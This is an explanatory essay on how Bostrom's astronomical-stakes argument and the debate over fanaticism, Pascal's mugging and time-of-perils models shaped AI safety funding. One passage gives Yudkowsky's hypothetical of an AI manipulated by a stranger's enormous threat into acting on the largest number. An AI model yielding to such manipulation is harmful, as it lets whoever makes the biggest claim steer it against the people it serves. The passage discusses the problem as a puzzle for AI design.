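# How astronomical-stakes reasoning shaped funding and priorities in AI safety

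## The argument from vast future value and the organisations it reached

Astronomical-stakes reasoning is the argument that possible future lives are so numerous that small changes in the chance of securing them outweigh nearly everything else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Over the next two decades, it spread among the philosophers, donors and researchers who were building the field of AI safety, which tries to make sure that AI systems do what people intend. It is harder to establish whether the argument influenced their donations and career choices than whether they had read it, because people have other reasons to worry about AI, including not wanting to die in a catastrophe.

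### The vocabulary

The argument depends on expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives has an expected value of a thousand lives, so someone who goes by expected value alone will prefer that gamble to saving nine hundred people for certain.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of a disaster that endangers billions of people, whether or not humanity could recover. Some writers set the threshold at the death of a tenth of everyone alive. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview about *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord said that the Black Death may have passed that mark, and that Europe lost something like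 a third of its people without civilisation collapsing. The distinction is central to astronomical-stakes reasoning because humanity would still have its long-term future if it recovered from a catastrophe.

*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) defines longtermism as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism holds that it is the most important one. Many people who hold either view belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others. Much of the movement's early attention went to global poverty, and Ord, one of its co-founders, worked on poverty before turning to existential risk.

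### Bostrom's argument, premise by premise

Bostrom starts by assuming that the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own, contains 10¹³ stars. He borrows an estimate that machinery around a single star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and takes a human brain to perform roughly 10¹⁷ or fewer. Each star could then run 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸ at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster means losing 10³⁸ possible lives, or about 10²⁹ per second.

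Bostrom also gives an estimate that counts only biological humans, for readers who doubt that a simulated mind is a person. If 10¹⁰ people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³, and every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. Bostrom's argument relies only on these figures being huge, not on their exact values.

The argument uses three moral premises to get from the number of future lives to a loss of value: the lives would be worth living, a good life counts for no less when many other people also have good lives, and it counts for no less when it comes later. Bostrom thinks the last two can be weakened, because the conclusion still holds if the future is discounted somewhat or if only one significant component of value adds up across people.

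Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk should take priority over faster technology, even if one second's delay means ten trillion fewer lives, because the same reasoning has to include the chance of never settling the stars at all. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone today could cause or prevent last for years or decades. One per cent of a billion-year future is ten million years, which is the basis for his most quoted comparison, that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. For a standard utilitarian, who wants the largest total of well-being, reducing existential risk becomes "priority number one, two, three and four".

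That last step does not depend on the enormous populations. Safety matters more than speed because the future is long compared with any delay, and this would be true even if the supercluster could hold only a thousand people. Population size starts to matter when safety is compared with something other than speed, such as a malaria programme whose benefits are measured in thousands of lives. Charitable donors face that choice, so the population figures became the memorable part of the paper. The title stuck as well, but its meaning shifted. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, a reference page on effective altruism's main discussion site, notes that writers who use the phrase usually mean the value lost by failing to expand, while Bostrom's title refers to the value lost through delay. The page suggests "astronomical stakes" for the former.

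Bostrom also worked out what follows for someone who rejects the moral premises. On a person-affecting view, our obligations are mainly to people who exist or will exist anyway, and nothing is lost if a happy person never comes into being. Extinction would then be bad because it would cut about 40 years from each of about six billion lives. Bostrom puts that loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing existential risk is very important but does not dominate everything else. But if people now alive have even a 1% chance of surviving long enough to enjoy an interstellar civilisation, their own stake could be astronomical too, and they would have to balance safety against getting the technology before they die. The founding text therefore already contains a present-generation case, which counts only people alive now or born soon. This case is weaker than the total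 utilitarian one and does not automatically favour safety over speed.

### From an exchange rate to a price

Ten years later Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, put the point in a form that is easier to carry around. He supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time. With lives of about a century, that gives 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 10², or 10¹⁶, future lives. Nobody leaves the planet in this scenario and no mind runs on a computer, so it is the most cautious of his estimates. Now reduce existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻², a millionth of it is 10⁻⁸, and

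10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

Bostrom argued that the future could be so valuable that a reduction in existential risk far too small to measure is worth a hundred million lives in expectation. Critics usually have this calculation in mind when they object to "fanaticism", the view that a large enough payoff, however unlikely, always outweighs a certain modest good. Bostrom drew from the calculation a rule of thumb he named maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", one in which no existential catastrophe happens.

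The multiplication converts a reduction in risk into an equivalent number of lives. A donor would still need to know whether anybody can reduce the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, and how much that would cost.

Nick Beckstead's 2013 Rutgers doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, set out four assumptions: the value of history is roughly the sum of the values of its periods; a period with flourishing people in it is better than an empty one; the timing of a period doesn't affect its value; and an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value. Beckstead then gave humanity a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if it got that far, a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion, which yields an expected 10 billion years. Reducing a risk by one in a million would then add 10,000 expected years, or a hundred centuries, which he judged at least a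 hundred times better than making the present century go twice as well. He thought it believable that humanity as a whole could achieve such a reduction, since it had already tracked most of the large asteroids and scaled back its nuclear arsenals.

Despite his title, Beckstead wrote that he had no great confidence in the thesis. He left open whether targeted work on particular risks is better than broad work such as improving education, whose indirect effects might also last for millennia. He also did not fully accept Bostrom's maxipok, because a lasting improvement in values or institutions might make the whole future slightly better without preventing any catastrophe, and might be easier to achieve. MacAskill (2025) has since built a research programme on this idea in *Better Futures*.

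Greaves and MacAskill (2021) put dollar figures on the argument in *The case for strong longtermism*. They compare three kinds of spending on the far future with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They make the comparison under three estimates of the expected number of future beings. The main estimate is 10²⁴, and the restricted one, which gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds, is 10¹⁴. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction in the coming century, and they estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. This would lower the risk by at least one in 100,000, or one in a trillion for each $100.

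| Expected future beings | Asteroid detection | Pandemic preparedness | AI safety and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main) | 300,000 | 200 million | 1 trillion |
| 10¹⁸ (low) | 0.3 | 200 | 1 million |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted) | 0.00003 | 0.02 | 100 |

*Lives, or their equivalent in value, gained on average per $100. Bednets: 0.025.*

Only the AI column beats the bednets in every row, but its inputs are also the least well supported. The asteroid figures start from a survey programme with a known cost and a measured result, whereas for AI safety Greaves and MacAskill concede that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on cost-effectiveness. Their 0.1% is deliberately lower than the 1–10% that they report as typical expert judgment. The 1% of catastrophes prevented is their own estimate, and every figure in the column is proportional to it. Someone who thinks the money would prevent a ten-thousandth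 of that share gets 0.01 lives in the bottom row, which is fewer than the bednets save.

These additions show that Bostrom's argument needs further premises before it supports a grant to an AI laboratory or a research group. His 2003 paper does not single out AI as a danger. A donor has to add that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, that work done now can make one less likely, and that few others are paying for that work. Greaves and MacAskill call this last premise, neglectedness, crucial to their case, and they are unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if a tenth of the world's income already went to such projects. None of the added premises depends on the number of future people, and a donor who cares only about people alive today would need them too.

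*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) brought the subject to general readers and supplied some of the missing probabilities. Ord estimated a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe in the next century, and a 1 in 10 chance of one caused by AI whose aims conflict with ours, which was more than all other sources combined. He also argued that an existential catastrophe would do terrible harm to the people living through it and betray the work of all the generations before them, so his case did not rest on future numbers alone. A reader could be convinced that AI risk deserved money and still think Bostrom's sums were absurd.

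### The organisations

Two research groups were active early. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and works on the danger from machines smarter than people. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it studied existential risk and other large questions about humanity's prospects until it closed in 2024.

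Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures. GiveWell, founded in 2007, is a charity evaluator that looks for the programmes that do the most good per dollar, mostly in global health. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy advises Good Ventures on most of its giving, and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. When Greaves and MacAskill were writing, it was the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, and it spent under $30 million a year on that work.

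Three smaller or shorter-lived funders also matter. Panels of advisers recommend how the Survival and Flourishing Fund should distribute its money, most of which comes from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations from the effective altruism community and makes mostly small grants, many to individuals. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues, and ended that November when his exchange, FTX, collapsed.

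AI safety needed people as well as money. 80,000 Hours, named after the length of a typical career, is a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their work. Its article *The case for reducing existential risks* argues for work on extinction risks and relies heavily on the claim that human-made dangers are now much greater than natural ones.

These organisations were closely connected, and Nick Beckstead brought the most careful version of the argument to half of them. According to MIRI's *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013), an interview from the summer after he finished his dissertation, he had already been a summer analyst at GiveWell and director of research at Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. He was also on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism and had just joined the Future of Humanity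 Institute. He later worked at Open Philanthropy and then ran the FTX Future Fund.

### When an argument counts as an influence

Such contact is easy to document but proves little about the argument's influence. An argument can motivate people, as when a student reads Bostrom and gives up medicine for computer science. It can provide a rule for dividing money, as when a foundation reserves a share of its budget for the far future because of the expected value there. It can also serve as public justification, as when a fund writes about trillions of unborn people on its website to explain grants it would have made anyway.

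In each of these roles, the argument influenced a decision only if the decision would have been different without it. For example, a grantmaker might sincerely care about the 10¹⁶ future lives and also believe that AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone within thirty years. If she would have approved the same grant just to protect her own children, the argument did not influence her decision.

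The test is strict. When two reasons are each sufficient for a decision, neither is necessary, so neither passes the test, even though it would be odd to say that the grantmaker acted for no reason. A reason can also pass the test for one decision and fail it for another by the same funder. The argument might be unnecessary to a foundation's choice to fund some AI safety research, but necessary to its choice to spend a further fifty million dollars there that it would otherwise have spent on bednets.

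## Philosophical objections to tiny chances of enormous value

Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the chance that a billion dollars spent on AI safety would prevent a catastrophe is one in 100,000. At those odds, the money would almost certainly prevent nothing, while the same sum spent on bednets would save about 250,000 lives. Anyone who prefers the AI spending for its expected value has to be comfortable with that trade. Several of the people who built the case for protecting the far future were uncomfortable with it and wrote some of the sharpest objections to their own case.

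In *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell separates two ideas within fanaticism. The first is about value, and holds that some outcomes, such as a galaxy full of happy people, are enormously good. The second is about risk, and holds that a minute chance of such an outcome can be worth a large and certain sacrifice. Someone can accept the first idea and reject the second.

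### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, came to the problem through the design of AI systems. In a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*, he imagined an AI that uses a formal version of Occam's razor, which treats a hypothesis as more probable the shorter the computer program that describes it. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. That number is far larger than 3↑↑↑3, which is itself a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with 7,625,597,484,987 layers.

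That number can be written in a few symbols, so the AI cannot greatly lower the threat's probability on grounds of complexity. The harm grows much faster than the probability shrinks. A person would dismiss the threat, but Yudkowsky feared that an AI would follow the calculation and base its actions on the largest number. He wrote that he had no satisfactory solution, and that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars.

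Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue with numbers small enough to multiply. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man would keep an ordinary promise. He still turns down an offer of 2,000 times the money, because he doubts that the mugger has that much. So the mugger claims magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and would keep any promise he made, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. Only then does the mugger name the prize, which is 10¹⁸ extra days of happy life, in exchange for a wallet that Pascal values at one happy day:

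10¹⁸ days × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days.

Pascal pays the mugger because he can find no flaw in the mathematics. If Pascal made a mistake, it was earlier, when he gave one probability for promises of every size and then let the mugger choose the size. While the mugger was promising money, Pascal had been protected because he trusted the promises less as they grew.

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), Dylan Balfour removes the mugger's magical powers, which made him easy to dismiss. The new mugger, who sits in a quiet pub and wants a pint, appeals to plausible facts about how long humanity might last and to the very small but real chance that an everyday action changes its course. Pascal cannot refuse on the grounds that such things never happen. He needs a general rule for turning down long shots, and it must be one he could also accept in other cases.

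### Fifty thousand trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, showed that every such rule has unwelcome consequences. In their story, you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by a tenth of a per cent.

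| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each ticket has almost ten times the expected value of the one before, so someone who goes by expected value accepts all 50,000 trades and dies that night.

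There are three ways to respond. You can accept every trade in the chain and agree that for any sure good, and any probability above zero, some finite payoff is large enough to make the gamble better. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and it is nearly the same as fanaticism. You can refuse one of the trades, which means that at some point no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for a slightly lower probability. They call this timidity. Or you can hold that every ticket is better than the one before but deny that the last is better than the first. This means rejecting transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to reject it, and they devote most of the paper to the drawbacks of the other two responses.

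A timid person has to explain why some trade is bad. One explanation could be that the value of extra happy years has a limit. This has some appeal for a single life, but much less for rescuing people, where saving ten thousand seems ten times as good as saving a thousand. Another could be that we should ignore any outcome whose probability falls below a threshold. But a 50% chance of ten happy years can be divided into many slightly different decades, each with a minute probability, and a person who ignored them all would turn down an excellent offer. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by having it ignore the extreme ends of the range of outcomes except to break ties, but they think the repaired rule still produces an especially implausible kind of timidity.

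Timidity can also forbid bets that look sensible. Suppose a raffle gives a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives. Changing the prize so that a win saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people the other 1% would surely make the raffle better. Changing those numbers again, to 100,000 and 998, would improve it further. After a thousand changes of this kind, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person who thinks the last raffle is no better than the first has to say which of the thousand changes did not improve it.

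In another of their arguments, some event will, with probability *p*, bring *n* happy people into existence in a distant galaxy, whatever you do. You can either create *n* people here in a different event, whose probability *q* is a trillion times smaller than *p*, or create a trillion times as many people here in the same event that populates the distant galaxy. The second option looks overwhelmingly better. But across the whole universe, the first option gives a population of *n* with probability *p* + *q*, while the second gives a much larger population with the very slightly lower probability *p*. In some cases of this form, a timid person must say that the slight loss of probability outweighs everything gained, even though they would have no reason to reject the second option if the distant galaxy were empty.

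### A defence of fanaticism, and Russell's reply

Most philosophers who noticed that expected value reasoning leads to fanaticism treated this as a problem for the reasoning. Hayden Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts the conclusion. In his test case, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets, which would certainly save one person from malaria, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson admits that his intuition favours the bednets, but he doesn't trust it because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance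 of a catastrophic loss.

He repeats the chain of trades but concedes that an opponent might reject one of the trades and accept the result. He then argues that this creates problems elsewhere. Doubling every payoff in two gambles leaves their structure unchanged, so it seems that it shouldn't change how they rank. A person who rejects fanaticism can keep this principle only by drawing a very sharp line between two nearly identical probabilities, such that an astronomical prize at the lower one is no better than a trivial prize at the higher one.

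Wilkinson's favorite argument draws on uncertainty about ancient history. Suppose you think a long shot is no better than a modest sure benefit, however much value the long shot could produce. If you judge outcomes by all the value in history, your total includes the lives of people in the Indus Valley between about 3300 and 1300 BCE, and nobody knows much about how those lives went. This uncertainty applies to both options. If it is wide enough, and leaves enough room for very good and very bad extremes, the long shot becomes at least as likely as the sure benefit to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some levels. Almost all decision theorists agree that you should prefer an option with this property, called stochastic dominance, so you must now take the long shot.

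But if you first spent years excavating, you could learn exactly how much value the Indus civilisation contained. Any figure would add the same amount to both options, and you would again find the long shot no better. You already know you will reach this judgement after the dig, yet you are not allowed to reach it now. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

The same mechanism might affect real decisions. Wilkinson cites Christian Tarsney's argument that our actual uncertainty about the value in the rest of the universe is wide enough to have this effect for many long shots with odds of one in a billion or better. If Tarsney is right, people who reject fanaticism will often have to choose as if they accepted it.

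Russell found that the principles behind these arguments also count against fanaticism. If fanaticism is true, a gamble whose prizes grow fast enough as they become less likely is better than every one of its possible results. If two gambles of this kind are independent and the second pays slightly more throughout, the second is clearly better. But once the second has been played, its result is a single prize, and the unplayed first gamble is better than that prize, whatever it is. So the fanatic also knows in advance that learning more will reverse her judgment, which is the same objection Wilkinson had raised against his opponents.

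The distant-galaxy argument relies on the idea that we can ignore whatever our choice leaves unchanged. Russell shows that this idea cannot be right in general if all that matters is the number of happy lives. In his example, a coin is tossed until it lands heads. Gamble W creates 2 lives if heads comes on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Gambles X and Y have the same probabilities but create one life fewer each time (1, 3, 7, and so on). W is better than either X or Y, so W here and another W in a distant galaxy should be better than X here and Y there. But an extra coin toss can link X and Y so that one of them always creates a single life and the other creates enough to match the total from the two Ws, since 1 + 3 = 2 + 2 and 1 + 7 = 4 + 4. Both pairs then create the same number of lives however the coins land, so neither pair can be better if only that number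 matters.

Weaker versions of both principles avoid the contradictions and still support fanaticism. The only reasons Russell could see for believing the weaker version of the galaxy principle equally support the full one. He writes that he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true.

Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most pressing objections to strong longtermism, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper. Their first reply is that denying fanaticism has implausible consequences, and they support it with the work of Wilkinson and of Beckstead and Thomas. Russell's draft, which came out a few months later, weakens this reply because accepting fanaticism also has implausible consequences.

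In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel answers the devil's trades by treating decision theory as a tool that people did without for most of history and can set aside when it gives bad results. This is a reasonable attitude to a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years. It is less helpful to a foundation assessing a grant proposal, where the numbers are large but not ridiculous and somebody has to judge whether the theory has failed.

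### Shrinking the estimate

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy, criticised donors who rank charities by rough estimates of expected value without accounting for how rough those estimates are. One of his examples was the claim that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best to support, because the stakes are so high that any imaginable chance of success would be enough. He did not object to trying to do the most good in expectation, but he thought these donors were calculating expected value badly.

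A restaurant with three 5-star reviews has a higher average than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75, but few people would trust it more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate addressed this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average score of 3.66. The same formula lowers the first restaurant's score to about 3.97 and the second's only to about 4.70. The imaginary reviews act as a prior, meaning what we should believe before we look at the particular case, and a small amount of evidence changes that belief only slightly.

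GiveWell asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, to work out the mathematics for charities. Suppose that the value of the things you might do follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that a particular action is worth *X*, with an error whose standard deviation is *s*. The best combined estimate weights each source by the inverse of its variance, which gives

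*X* ÷ (*s*² + 1).

An estimate of 10 with an error of 0.5 shrinks to 8, and with an error of 1 it shrinks to 5. In cases like Pascal's mugging, the error *s* is about as large as the claim *X*, so the estimate shrinks to about *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1). When *X* is above 1, a bigger claim therefore leads to a smaller estimate.

| Claimed value | Counting it at face value with a 0.01% chance of being right | After shrinking towards the prior |
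|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |

The values in the middle column grow without limit, so the mugger can win by making his threat large enough. In the right-hand column, threatening one person works better for him than threatening a million.

This argument is elegant, but it depends mostly on the bell curve. The curve has very thin tails, so a donor who adopts it assumes from the start that an action a million times better than usual is practically impossible. If the best actions are thousands of times better than ordinary ones, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale may fit better. If the typical action has a value of 1 and the prior and the estimate are equally uncertain, that curve reduces a claimed value of a million to about a thousand, which still beats most alternatives. Yudkowsky's version of the mugging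 is even harder to answer, because he started from a prior under which probabilities fall much more slowly than payoffs can rise. Karnofsky did not claim to know which prior is right. He admitted that nobody knows the proper comparison group for a charity, and he trusted his intuitions more than the formal model.

His approach also differs from the philosophers' in what a funder should do next. More thinking about fanaticism will not change the odds of a bet. But if the trouble with AI safety is a poorly supported estimate, a funder can investigate, talk to researchers, make a few small grants and see how they turn out. As the evidence improves, the funder can shrink the estimate less. A funder who reasons this way could reject an argument for AI safety one year and give the field a great deal of money some years later, without changing its mind about the value of future people.

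In 2014 Karnofsky expressed the same caution less mathematically by contrasting "sequence thinking" with "cluster thinking". A sequence thinker breaks a decision into questions, makes a best guess at each, and acts on what the chain of answers implies. Bostrom's calculation, which multiplies 10¹⁶ lives by a small reduction in risk, is sequence thinking, and a single huge number in the chain decides the result. A cluster thinker considers several separate perspectives, such as the calculation, expert views and the record of similar projects, and limits the weight of each, so a huge number in the calculation need not decide the result.

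GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* compares two decisions that have the same expected value on paper, although one depends on much shakier reasoning. The ordinary expected value rule treats them as equal. A cluster thinker hesitates more over the shaky one, even if the person who made the estimate has already tried to adjust the probability for doubt. The drawback is that cluster thinking has no formula for how much weight each argument should get. Two funders can use it and reach opposite conclusions, and an outsider will find it hard to tell which one made a mistake. It will also give too little weight to an argument that is strange but important and true.

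In September 2022 Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, returned to the theme in an essay warning that effective altruism is about maximisation and that maximisation is perilous. Maximising one thing means giving up everything else for it whenever the two conflict, which is safe only for people who are sure they have picked the right thing. He thought that most effective altruists avoided the danger by being moderate people with a mixture of values, and that the movement's core idea did little to keep them moderate. This objection applies even when a payoff is certain, so it is broader than the worry about small probabilities.

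Beckstead and Thomas show why a maximiser may still be reckless even if she accounts for her moral doubts by giving each moral theory a probability and maximising across all of them. If she does this in the standard expected-utility way, any credence in a reckless theory makes her reckless too, because its stakes outweigh those of the others. Karnofsky's moderation therefore has to come from outside the calculation.

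### Whether AI risk is a tiny-probability case

Many people who work on AI safety think none of this applies to them, because they can point to estimates as high as Ord's 1 in 10, and nobody calls a doctor's warning of a 10% chance of death a mugging. The EA Forum's reference page *Pascal's mugging* includes a related reply, that reducing existential risk is no more a mugging than voting is. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 2015 LessWrong post, complains that people had begun to use the term for any argument with low odds and huge stakes, when the original puzzle concerned probabilities too small to care about.

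But a donor needs to know the probability that her money prevents the catastrophe, which can be many orders of magnitude lower than the 10% probability of the catastrophe itself. The table below still assumes that a billion dollars would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes, and also assumes that smaller sums would prevent proportionally fewer.

| Spending | Chance of preventing a catastrophe, if its probability is 0.1% | If its probability is 10% |
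|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 million |

Even if AI were so dangerous that the donor's odds of making the difference were a hundred times better, a $10,000 donation would still have a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of doing so. Individual researchers also have a small chance. If a field of a thousand researchers has a one-in-a-hundred chance of averting a disaster, each has on average a one-in-100,000 chance of being the person who made the difference.

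The comparison with voting helps explain why odds like these need not be alarming. Each vote is very unlikely to decide a national election because so many people vote, but the votes together certainly decide it, so voters as a group are not relying on a tiny chance. In their other reply to the fanaticism objection, Greaves and MacAskill similarly argue that the chances are not extreme when a whole society acts, although they look much worse for an individual donor. People also act on small chances in everyday life, for example by wearing seat belts on journeys where the risk of death is far below one in 100,000.

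Chances can also be small because the whole project might be useless, and the comparison with voting fails in that case. We know that elections have winners and roughly how often they are close, but no one has a record of averted AI catastrophes. Karnofsky's adjustment therefore applies fully to the 1% used in the table, even for a reader who is quite sure that AI is dangerous. The true figure could even be negative if the research speeds up the technology it was meant to make safe.

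One objection to maximising expected value is that a person's life is too short for long shots to succeed. Wilkinson replies that countless people are making moral decisions, and that the policy will do well across all of them. This reply works best when the bets are independent, as when thousands of donors each back a different medical trial. AI safety funding is mostly a bet on how one technology turns out, so if the field has misunderstood the problem, its donors' contributions will tend to fail together.

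How much the fanaticism objection matters therefore depends on who is deciding. A person who gives $100 to AI safety because of 10²⁴ future lives, and who considers only the difference her own gift makes, is taking a gamble like Pascal's wager. A foundation considering whether to build up a whole field faces odds closer to those in the top row of the table. If it thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, it can accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing one without being fanatical. At odds like that, the spending may be justified even without counting future lives, a question that philosophers such as David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney have examined with explicit models.

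## Models that test whether the far future is needed

Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 6. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a risk this high tends to make protecting the far future less valuable, because a species that faces such odds every century can't expect to have a long future. People who quote Ord's figure usually treat it as a reason to spend more on that protection.

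### What one safer century is worth

Thorstad accepts his opponents' ethics: he maximises expected value and counts future people in full. He starts with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, *v*. Every century also brings the same probability, *r*, that humanity dies out, after which nothing of value happens. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − *r*, the first two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on, so the expected value of the whole future is

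*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like the present one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves all later risks as they were. The chance of getting through the century rises by *f* × *r*. Getting through it is worth *v* for the century itself, plus *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r* for everything afterwards, and those add up to *v* ÷ *r*. The gain is therefore

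*f* × *r* × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*.

The value of cutting the risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving it for a hundred years is worth half a century of human life whether it started at 20% or at 2%, and removing it entirely for that time is worth one century. A higher risk leaves more danger to remove, but it also means that humanity will probably die out soon afterwards. If we measure the cut in percentage points instead, a higher risk makes it less valuable. The same cut is worth a hundredth as much at a risk of 20% as at 0.2%.

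Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives requires humanity to last ten million centuries. For even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, extinction risk would have to stay below about two in a million per century.

Thorstad tests several assumptions that might restore a large value to reducing existential risk. If the *N*th century from now is worth *N*² times as much as this one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth almost 50,000 centuries like this one when the risk per century is 0.2%, but only 4.5 when it is 20%. If all centuries are instead equally valuable and one action could cut the risk by a tenth in every century, someone who puts the risk at 20% per century should value that action at only five-ninths of a century.

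What does work is to assume a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. Let the perils last *N* centuries and let the risk afterwards be *s*. Cutting this century's risk by *f* now gains

*f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v*(1 − *s*) ÷ *s*,

plus a small amount, never more than *f* × *v*, for the perilous centuries themselves. In words, this is the risk removed, times the chance of surviving the remaining perils, times the value of a safe future.

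| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

*Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in centuries of human life, if the risk during the perils is 20% per century.*

For reducing risk now to be very valuable, the period of high risk has to be short as well as temporary. Thorstad compares humanity to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger will end after the weekend, she should do everything she can to survive it. If it will last all year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she might as well enjoy the time she has.

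### Why the risk might not fall

Thorstad doubts that risk will drop so far so soon. Pessimists attribute the present danger to destructive technology, which will keep developing. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a single world state would have at most twenty times as much reason as they do to prevent a global disaster, and the pessimist needs a much bigger change. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at 1 in 10,000 per century. A few colonists on Mars would also be unlikely to defeat a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth.

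He has more respect for an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which societies spend more on safety as they get richer, so the risk falls towards zero. But in that model the danger comes from consumption, whereas people who worry about AI think it comes from the technology. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources optimally, and pessimists object that they don't.

The paper leaves out the possibility that matters most for AI safety, that AI itself might end the perils. Thorstad mentions in a footnote Bostrom's suggestion that advanced AI could put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk, but says he can't address it in one paper. Someone who expects a well-behaved superintelligence to make the world safe within a few decades already believes in a short time of perils, and can keep the enormous estimates of value. But her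 case then depends on a forecast of how AI will affect humanity's security, as well as on how many people could live in the future.

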